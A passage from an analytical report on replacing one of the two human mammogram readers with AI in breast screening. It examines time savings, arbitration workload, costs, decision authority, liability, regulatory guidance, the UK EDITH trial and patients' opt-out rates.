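| Total read-equivalents if *k* = 5 | 50,493 | 33,809 | 57,956 | 38,208 |
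| Saving | | 33% | | 34% |

Dividing the time saved by the routine readings alone gives the published percentages of 36% at the first centre (16,684 / 46,038) and 44% at the second (19,748 / 45,166). The paper does not state its denominator, but it seems to have left existing arbitrations out of the original workload while counting them in the saving. The companion paper by Kelly and colleagues includes them in the original workload, and its 32.1% saving matches its counts (195,983 read-equivalents with AI and 288,616 without).

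The difference matters most at the second centre, which already arbitrated 11.3% of cases. When existing arbitrations are included, a centre that arbitrates every flag saves almost the same share of time as one that arbitrates only disagreements, although the published figures suggest that it saves considerably more.

These counts also cover only women whose mammograms the AI could process. Warren and colleagues excluded another 8.7%, who would still need two human readers. If those women went to arbitration as often as the others, the saving across both centres would be about 31%.

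### Radiologists and radiographers

The total saving also does not show who does the work. For 100,000 women at the first London centre's rates, AI removes 100,000 routine readings but increases arbitration from about 19,400 read-equivalents to 46,900. At 25 seconds per read-equivalent, this saves nearly 700 hours of routine reading and adds about 190 hours of arbitration.

Kelly and colleagues note that some services have radiographers who read mammograms but do not arbitrate. The table shows how radiologists' workload would change if only they arbitrated, depending on who does the routine reading.

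| Routine reading | Radiologists' read-equivalents before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographers do all of it | 19,400 | 46,900 | +142% |
| One radiographer and one radiologist, AI replaces the radiographer | 119,400 | 146,900 | +23% |
| One radiographer and one radiologist, AI replaces the radiologist | 119,400 | 46,900 | −61% |
| Radiologists do all of it | 219,400 | 146,900 | −33% |

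A service with mixed pairs could therefore either increase its radiologists' reading work or cut it by more than half, depending on which reader AI replaces. If AI instead takes readings evenly from both professions, radiologists save time only if they were doing more than about 28% of the routine reading. At the second centre, where AI adds fewer arbitrations, the threshold is about 13%.

Few services are likely to have radiographers do all the routine reading. Of the 759 English readers in the study described earlier, 314 were radiographers. If the other 445 did a proportionate share of the reading and all of the arbitration, AI would cut their workload by about 23% at the first centre's rates. That saving is useful, but a service that planned its radiologists' hours around the 33% total would overestimate it.

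Changes in recall affect radiologists' hours too. The first centre's recall rate fell by 0.6 percentage points, which means 600 fewer women per 100,000 coming to assessment clinics. If a radiologist spent 20 minutes on each woman, that would free 200 hours, about as much as the extra arbitration takes. The second centre's recall rate did not fall, so it would not save these hours. Kelly and colleagues say that measuring the effect on clinics would require a study in which AI influences real care.

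Arbitration hours are also harder to schedule, because a panel needs two or more people to be free together, while a radiographer can read a batch of mammograms alone at any time. A service that screens 25,000 women a year at the first centre's rates would go from about 19 arbitrations a week to 45. With *k* at 5, this adds only about an hour a week, but a meeting that used to fit into a lunch break may need its own slot in the rota.

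### Mammograms the AI cannot read

The share of mammograms that the AI could not process was under 1% in MASAI, 8.7% in Warren and colleagues' study and 10.4% in GEMINI. The software in London could not process mammograms that showed implants, did not have exactly four images, or needed repeating for technical reasons. The women it excluded did not differ significantly from the rest in age, ethnicity, deprivation or type of screen, so the additional readings for these mammograms would probably be spread fairly evenly across a service's clinics.

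A service can plan for a steady 9%, but failures are harder to staff for. The coding error in GEMINI kept the images of 29% of the women who attended from reaching the AI. Because of this error and the exclusion of women outside the software's intended use, the AI read the mammograms of only about 63% of those eligible. If the service had already been relying on AI to save 31% of its readings, it would have saved only about 20%.

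If the AI failed completely, every mammogram would need a second human reader again. Screening is less urgent than emergency care, so a service could let mammograms wait for a few days. If the failure lasted weeks, the service would need to bring back readers it had moved to other work, pay temporary staff or accept a growing queue. It would need the same readers if it suspended the AI because of a badly set operating point. None of the published savings figures account for the cost of keeping such staff available.

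### Paper worksheets and manual entry

AI also changes the work of the staff who move cases between readers. Kelly and colleagues studied the workflow at nine NHS services and found that eight relied on paper. A paper worksheet travels with each case and shows which reading comes next, and staff use it to check that the service sends women the correct results. Software cannot pick up or fill in the worksheet, so someone has to do this for the AI unless the service goes fully digital.

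At the time of the study, the national screening software could not automatically record an AI result. If a clerk took 10 seconds to type in each result, screening 100,000 women would add about 280 hours of clerical work. The first centre's net saving in reading time is about 500 hours, at 25 seconds per read-equivalent. A clerk's hour costs less than a radiologist's and is easier to find, so the service might still benefit overall. Full digitisation would remove this clerical work, but Kelly and colleagues expect it to require extensive investment.

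The AI itself does not slow the process down. In live testing, its result was ready a median of 18 minutes after the screen, while the first human reading came about two days after the screen.

### Keeping readers in practice

With fewer mammograms to read, readers may lose practice. A service that screens 25,000 women a year has 50,000 routine readings, enough for ten people to meet England's minimum of 5,000 a year each. If AI replaces one reader and 8.7% of mammograms are still read by two people, the service has about 27,000 readings for people to do, enough for five of them to meet the minimum.

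A shortage of readers would only partly solve this problem. If three of the ten posts were vacant, the remaining seven people would have about 3,900 readings each. The service would still have to give the reading to fewer people, ask for a lower minimum, or count another kind of practice towards it.

The national figures show a similar gap. The 759 readers in England averaged roughly 5,400 readings a year, and that average would fall to about 2,900 if they all continued reading alongside AI. As described earlier, readers who do fewer readings raise somewhat more false alarms, though lack of practice may not be the cause.

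Replacing a reader with AI could affect new readers more. The GEMINI centre pairs readers who have less than three years' experience with experienced ones, and AI would take the experienced reader's place. A service could keep two human readers whenever a newcomer reads first, but it would then save no time on those mammograms. If newcomers did a fifth of the first readings, this would reduce the first London centre's saving, after allowing for the 8.7%, from about 30% to 24%.

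Sharma and colleagues suggest that services could use some of the saved time for training. This could work well if trainees spent that time reading old mammograms with known outcomes, which would include far more cancers than a normal screening list. But no published study appears to have measured how working with AI affects trainees' skill at reading mammograms, and the effect could take years to emerge.

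### Capio Sankt Göran since June 2023

The Stockholm hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD has used AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram since June 2023. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital invites 80,000 women a year, of whom 75% to 80% attend. Before the change, radiologists were working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. Dembrower, the head physician, told a conference in September 2025 that the queues and out-of-hours work had ended.

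According to AuntMinnie's report of an earlier talk, reading time fell by 36%, and waiting times fell from five or six weeks to zero. The share of examinations flagged for consensus discussion rose from 7.4% to 8.7%. Under the formula, a 36% saving at these rates implies a *k* of about 7, or three to four readings' worth of time from each of two radiologists. This estimate is rough because the report does not explain how the hospital measured reading time.

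The queue's disappearance is the strongest sign that the saving is real, because it does not depend on how arbitrations are counted. But other changes at the hospital could have contributed, and neither report mentions a comparison with a hospital that did not adopt AI. All the hospital's radiologists are also qualified to arbitrate, so it could move time from reading to discussion without needing different staff.

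The clinical results warrant more caution because the published figures are inconsistent or incomplete. AuntMinnie reported that cancer detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000 women. But the counts in the same report, 93 cancers in 16,217 examinations before AI and 154 in 26,629 with it, give rates of 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000 examinations, which is almost no change. Nicholls gives later figures, a 12.2% rise in detection and a 26% fall in recall, but not the numbers of women and cancers needed to check them.

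Nicholls also reports a 13% fall in false positives. This must refer to the share of recalled women who did not have cancer, because if recalls fell by 26% while detection rose, the number of false alarms must have fallen by more than 26%. The hospital's radiologists therefore probably saved time in assessment clinics as well as in reading. Dembrower said that staff gave more attention to women with a diagnosis.

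### Whether AI saves money

Vargas-Palacios and colleagues modelled the cost of using AI as the second reader in the NHS. They simulated 100,000 women over their lifetimes, with a human reading costing £5.90 and an AI reading £4.72. Kheiron, the maker, supplied the AI's price and the £35,000 set-up cost.

AI reduced the lifetime cost of care by £4.89 per woman, out of about £3,700, but also shortened her time in full health by the equivalent of less than an hour. At the NHS's usual threshold of £20,000 for an additional year of full health, AI had a 54% chance of being cost-effective. This rose to 61% if expensive temporary staff did a fifth of the human reading. AI is therefore more likely to be worth paying for in a service that already struggles to find readers.

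The model probably underestimates arbitration. It assumes that the AI correctly passes 97.3% of women without cancer, slightly more than a human reader does. At the English centres in Sharma and colleagues' published study, the same company's software passed only about 90%. At 97.3%, AI would add few or no arbitrations, but in that study they nearly quadrupled.

AI saves £1.18 per woman on the second reading, but the cost of extra arbitrations could exceed that saving. If each arbitration takes as long as five readings, at £5.90 per reading, the 5.5 extra arbitrations per 100 women at the first London centre would cost £1.62 per woman screened, a net loss of 44 pence. At the second centre, the extra arbitrations would cost only 74 pence per woman, a net saving of 44 pence.

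Fewer recalls could easily outweigh such a loss. In the model, tests for a recalled woman cost about £314, so the fall in recall at the first centre would save about £1.90 per woman screened. The model's own results are also sensitive to false alarms. If the AI correctly passed 99% of women without cancer, the NHS could pay up to £8.85 per mammogram for it, more than a human reading costs. In a scenario where the AI was worse than double reading at both finding cancers and avoiding false alarms, it was not cost-effective even with no charge per scan.

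The model also assumes that consultant radiologists do all the reading. Using radiographers, who cost less, would make ordinary double reading cheaper and weaken the financial case for AI. But the model leaves out the value of what radiologists could do with the time they save. For a hospital with women waiting for biopsies, that time may be worth more than the £5.90 saved on each reading.

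## Which decisions are left to people

Hospitals that use AI in breast screening usually say a person makes the final decision, which is mostly accurate for recall. A service also has to decide which women to clear, when to order a second look, where to set the AI's operating point and how many people read each mammogram. AI influences several of these decisions even where it cannot recall anyone.

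### Five powers

| Power | Substitution | Triage in MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a woman | One reader and AI if neither flags her, otherwise the arbitrators | One radiologist for scores of 1 to 9, two for a score of 10, or a consensus discussion |
| Demand another look | The reader or AI, by flagging the mammogram | AI, by giving a score of 10, or a radiologist, by referring the case |
| Recall a woman | Arbitrators, or the reader and AI together if the service arbitrates only disagreements | Radiologists |
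| Set the operating point | The service, the research team or the maker | The trial team, using the maker's scale |
| Decide who reads | The service, with one rule for every mammogram the AI can process | The AI score, under the trial team's rule |

When AI replaces one of the two readers, it cannot clear or recall a woman alone, but if it agrees with the remaining reader, there is no second human opinion. In the Stockholm trial by Dembrower and colleagues, the first radiologist and the AI both judged 50,609 of 55,581 mammograms (91%) normal. If AI had replaced the second radiologist, only one person would have looked at these mammograms. They included those of the 8 women whose cancers only the second radiologist had flagged.

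With one radiologist and AI as the two readers, at least 38% of the Stockholm arbitration discussions would have taken place only because the AI flagged the case.

If AI and the reader both flag a mammogram in a service that arbitrates only disagreements, the woman is recalled for further tests after only one person has seen her images. At the first London centre in the study by Warren and colleagues, this would have happened to about 1.6% of women, or roughly two in five of those recalled. Sending these cases to arbitration too would mean that a second person reviewed the images before every recall, but it would add about 1.6 arbitrations per 100 women.

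In MASAI, the AI score, not a radiologist, determined whether one or two people read a mammogram. Fewer mammograms scored 10 than Lång and colleagues had planned for, so about 1,100 more women in the safety analysis had one reader instead of two.

People set the AI's operating point, but they may not be the people who will arbitrate its flags. In London, Kelly and colleagues chose an operating point for each service that would find as many cancers as possible within clinical and operational limits. They leave open whether a service should accept more false alarms, and perhaps less trust from readers, to find more cancers. That choice determines how many cases arbitrators get, so a service could reasonably give them a say.

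### People decide every recall

Capio Sankt Göran has replaced one radiologist with AI but still sends every flagged case to a discussion between radiologists. Nicholls reports that Dembrower called the radiologist "the lead and the decision maker" when asked, in effect, who is responsible and who decides.

This arrangement makes it clear who made each recall decision, and it protects women from most of the AI's false alarms.

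But arbitrators can also discard much of what AI adds, as the London pairs did with most of the later cancers. The arrangement also covers only decisions to recall. Most women get an all-clear after one person, instead of two, has looked at their mammograms.

### A presumption in favour of the highest scores

The MASAI protocol required readers to recall women whose AI scores were in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The table shows what readers found at each score level in the trial's safety analysis, excluding 306 women whose mammograms had no score.

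| AI score | Human readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, below the highest 1% | Two | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| Highest 1% | Two | 490 | 136 | 3.6 |

The highest-scoring group made up 1.2% of women in practice and contained 56% of the cancers found in the AI arm. Readers recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 72% of those recalled had cancer. They dismissed the other 301, or 61% of the group. Either most of these very high scores came from plainly harmless features, or readers used the exception more freely than its wording suggests.

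Lång and colleagues mention several options, including a stricter rule that would recall the whole group automatically. At least 28% of the 490 women in the group had cancer, about the same share as among all the women recalled in the AI arm, so at first sight automatic recall seems no more wasteful than the trial's ordinary decisions.

That average is misleading because readers had already recalled the 136 women with known cancers. The rule would have added only the 301 women they had dismissed, raising the recall rate from 2.2% to 2.9%. No one knows how many of these women had cancer, because they had no further tests. Following them up would show whether the readers' exception protected women or delayed diagnosis for some of them.

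A presumption makes arbitrators find a reason to dismiss an AI flag rather than a reason to accept it, so it would help most if they tend to undervalue flags, as the Stockholm results suggest. MASAI also marked these cases in the worklist so that radiologists could read them promptly.

But presuming recall only for the highest scores may do little to catch the cancers that arbitrators currently miss. Many cancers with those scores are probably visible to any experienced reader. In earlier studies, fewer than half of interval cancers had scores even in the top tenth, and probably far fewer have scores in the top hundredth. Automatically recalling everyone with a score of 10 would catch more of the missed cancers, but among those women outside the highest 1%, readers found only one cancer for every 33 women.

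### AI as the only first reader

Under the third arrangement, AI reads every mammogram alone and people see only those it flags. By the Stockholm trial's estimate, this would have found 246 cancers instead of 250, with 47% fewer recalls. The number of women without cancer who were recalled would have fallen by 55%, from 1,379 to 615.

With this option, hundreds of women would have avoided unnecessary tests, and the hospital would have needed no routine human readings. Nicholls reports that interest there is now turning to it.

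The estimate is less reliable than it looks because in nine out of ten of these recalls, the arbitrators knew that a radiologist had also flagged the mammogram. The AI also cleared 23 women whose cancers the trial found because a radiologist had flagged their mammograms, which nobody would have looked at in an AI-only service.

Dembrower and colleagues say that AI-only reading would first have to take account of earlier mammograms and clinical information such as symptoms. They also raise questions about medical responsibility, public acceptance, the training of radiologists and the certification of AI systems, because a large proportion of mammograms would never be assessed by a qualified doctor.

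Removing human readers would also make a badly set operating point harder to notice. In London, the research team spotted the problem partly by comparing the AI's flag rate with the first readers'. To keep a similar check, an AI-only service would need people to read a random sample of mammograms.

A narrower version would let AI clear only mammograms with low scores. Speaking about Germany in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, Alexander Katalinic cites simulations in which workload fell by up to 57% if nobody read the normal images. Germany will have more mammograms to read because it is extending screening to more age groups.

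MASAI's results show why this is tempting. Mammograms scoring 1 to 7 accounted for about two thirds of readings in the AI arm but only 6 of its 244 cancers. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours on this group for each cancer they found.

At a rate of six missed cancers among 40,000 women, a programme the size of England's would miss about 320 cancers a year that it now finds. MASAI's readers also knew that these mammograms had low scores, so more careful reading might have found more cancers. Women's own reports of symptoms prompted a quarter of the recalls among those scoring 1 to 9 (114 of 440), so a service would need another way to act on reported symptoms. The *Nature Medicine* trial described earlier took this approach and did not meet its standard for recall.

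### When a final say amounts to control

The right to overrule AI gives arbitrators real control only if they have time to examine the case, enough information to judge it and a way to learn from their mistakes. They may run short of time first, because arbitrations can more than double while the number of arbitrators stays the same. A rushed panel could start dismissing AI flags by habit or accepting them to avoid an argument.

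Arbitrators in Stockholm had more information than the London pairs, who saw no AI scores, but neither group got quick feedback on the women they did not recall.

Even a well-informed reader may not be fully independent of the AI. Lång and colleagues designed MASAI to use AI's influence on radiologists, expecting that knowing the AI's risk score would make them less inclined to recall women with low-risk mammograms and more inclined to recall those with high-risk ones. The trial found more cancers with no rise in false alarms, so this influence may well have helped. But the software was shaping decisions that formally belonged to the radiologists. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could also lead readers to rely on AI too much over time.

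One test of a human veto is whether it separates women with cancer from women without it. In London, the veto did this for cancers that the original screening had found but not for those found later, so it removed most of the AI's possible early detections.

The veto was still a safeguard for the great majority of the women it affected, who did not have cancer. But it was a loss for the few whose cancer the AI had marked correctly, and they would not know it had happened.

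A service has options between dismissing a high-scoring flag and recalling the woman. It could dismiss the flag but invite her back after a year, or require a second pair of arbitrators to agree before dismissing it. Both options would take staff time, and no trial described here has tested either.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

Lång and colleagues give both a clinical and a legal reason for leaving recall decisions to radiologists. They call this a practical way to meet existing medicolegal requirements, whereas using AI as the only reader raises unsettled legal and ethical questions. At the conference where Dembrower spoke, the Viennese radiologist Pascal Baltzer also asked for legal clarity and said that AI was ready to assist radiologists but not to replace them.

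Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, takes a similar view in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). He sees MASAI as a reorganisation of radiologists' work, and wants clear regulation, transparency and monitoring for bias. These clinicians' opinions show where doctors see uncertainty, but not how a legal claim over a missed cancer would be resolved. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but naming a person to provide it does not settle who is liable.

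A person who remains the formal decision maker can be held responsible for things they do not control. If one reader and the AI both miss a cancer, only one clinician has passed the mammogram, instead of two as before. If arbitrators dismiss a correct AI flag, the record may show that the software marked the tumour and a named person overruled it. Fear of blame could lead arbitrators to recall women they would otherwise clear.

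No individual reader can correct a badly chosen operating point, so responsibility for it should rest with whoever chose the setting and was meant to monitor it. Kelly and colleagues call for central oversight and for regulation that includes pre-agreed plans for changing an AI system after it is introduced.

### What authorities allow

As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines suggest that organised screening programmes should not use single reading supported by AI. They suggest using AI to support two human readers instead, which might improve detection but would not reduce the number of routine readings. Both recommendations are conditional, meaning that services may have good reasons to depart from them, and the Commission rates the certainty of the supporting evidence as very low.

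The guidelines are also based on old evidence. According to the European Commission's *Working groups* page, the expert group decided on its AI recommendations in July 2023. Dembrower and colleagues published their trial two months later, and MASAI's interval cancer results came out in January 2026. A new review would have much more evidence to consider, though it could still favour two human readers.

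The NHS programme requires two human readers, and Kelly and colleagues say its guidelines and software would both have to change before AI could replace one. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) makes recommendations on major changes to screening, according to *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021). An evidence review and a UK NSC position statement have since replaced that guidance, which the government has withdrawn.

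*UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) describes the committee's test as whether AI maximises benefits and minimises harms to the women screened. It stresses that AI should maintain or improve specificity, so detecting more cancers would not be enough if many more healthy women came back for tests. The UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective evaluation.

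The live services in Sweden and Denmark described earlier accept one human reading where the Commission suggests two, but they do not let AI clear a woman on its own. Danish national guidelines rule out replacing both readers with AI. Capio Sankt Göran worked with the authorities on security, ethics and law before replacing one reader.

### EDITH

The UK's main test of AI in breast screening is EDITH, a randomised trial planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arms: ordinary double reading, substitution and triage. The trial randomly assigns each whole clinic day to one arm and each centre to one AI product.

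In the triage arm, one person reads low-scoring mammograms and two read high-scoring ones. Mammograms with very high AI scores always go to arbitration, whatever the readers think, whereas in MASAI the default was to recall the woman.

Under EDITH's registration, at least one person will read every mammogram and at least two will make the final decision on cancer detection. The two-person rule cannot cover every all-clear, since one reader may pass a low-scoring mammogram alone. It makes more sense as a rule about recall. If so, EDITH would not allow one reader and AI to recall a woman without a second person, whereas the first London centre could.

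EDITH aims to find at least 1 more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, a target based on MASAI, with no more than 2 additional recalls per 1,000. Substitution may not reach the cancer target, since in both Stockholm and London it added about 0.2 recalled women with cancer per 1,000 screened. If EDITH's arbitrators overrule AI as often as the London pairs did, the substitution arm could miss the target even if the software flags many more cancers. Fiona Gilbert, who co-leads the trial, told Imperial College London's O'Hare that the London results will inform how EDITH handles mammograms that a person passes and AI flags.

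Xinhua (2026) reported on 24 November that the trial had started in Cambridgeshire, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed in December that it was recruiting. According to the registration, the first women were due to join in May. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028. The main analysis will not include interval cancers, which need about three more years of follow-up, so the full results are unlikely before late 2031.

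The NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method, according to Xinhua. Services will therefore have to staff double reading for several more years. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

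### What women have accepted

Few women opt out of AI when a study lets them. About 0.2% did so in MASAI, as did 43 women in the London live test, which collected 10,878 cases.

These figures suggest little active resistance, but they are weak evidence of support. Women were included unless they opted out, some may not have read the information, and in London the AI had no effect on anyone's care. Neither study offered screening without a human reader. The Stockholm trial has AI-only results, but it has no opt-out figure because the Swedish ethics authority waived individual consent.

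EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that they can ask, before or during their appointment, for two human readers without AI. If they opt out later, AI may already have helped read their images. Women in the trial will not know which group they are in.

The sheet describes one use of AI as looking for cancers that the NHS expert might have missed, while the registration describes the same arm as replacing the second reader. Although the sheet says elsewhere that "at least one NHS expert" will read the images in the AI groups, a woman could easily think AI is an additional check and not notice that it may replace a person. A low opt-out rate would then be weak evidence that women accept the replacement.

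EDITH's researchers will also interview a small number of women about why they opted out and how acceptable they find AI. They could learn more by asking both these women and those who stayed in whether they would accept one human reader instead of two, or no human reader for most mammograms but perhaps half as many recalls.
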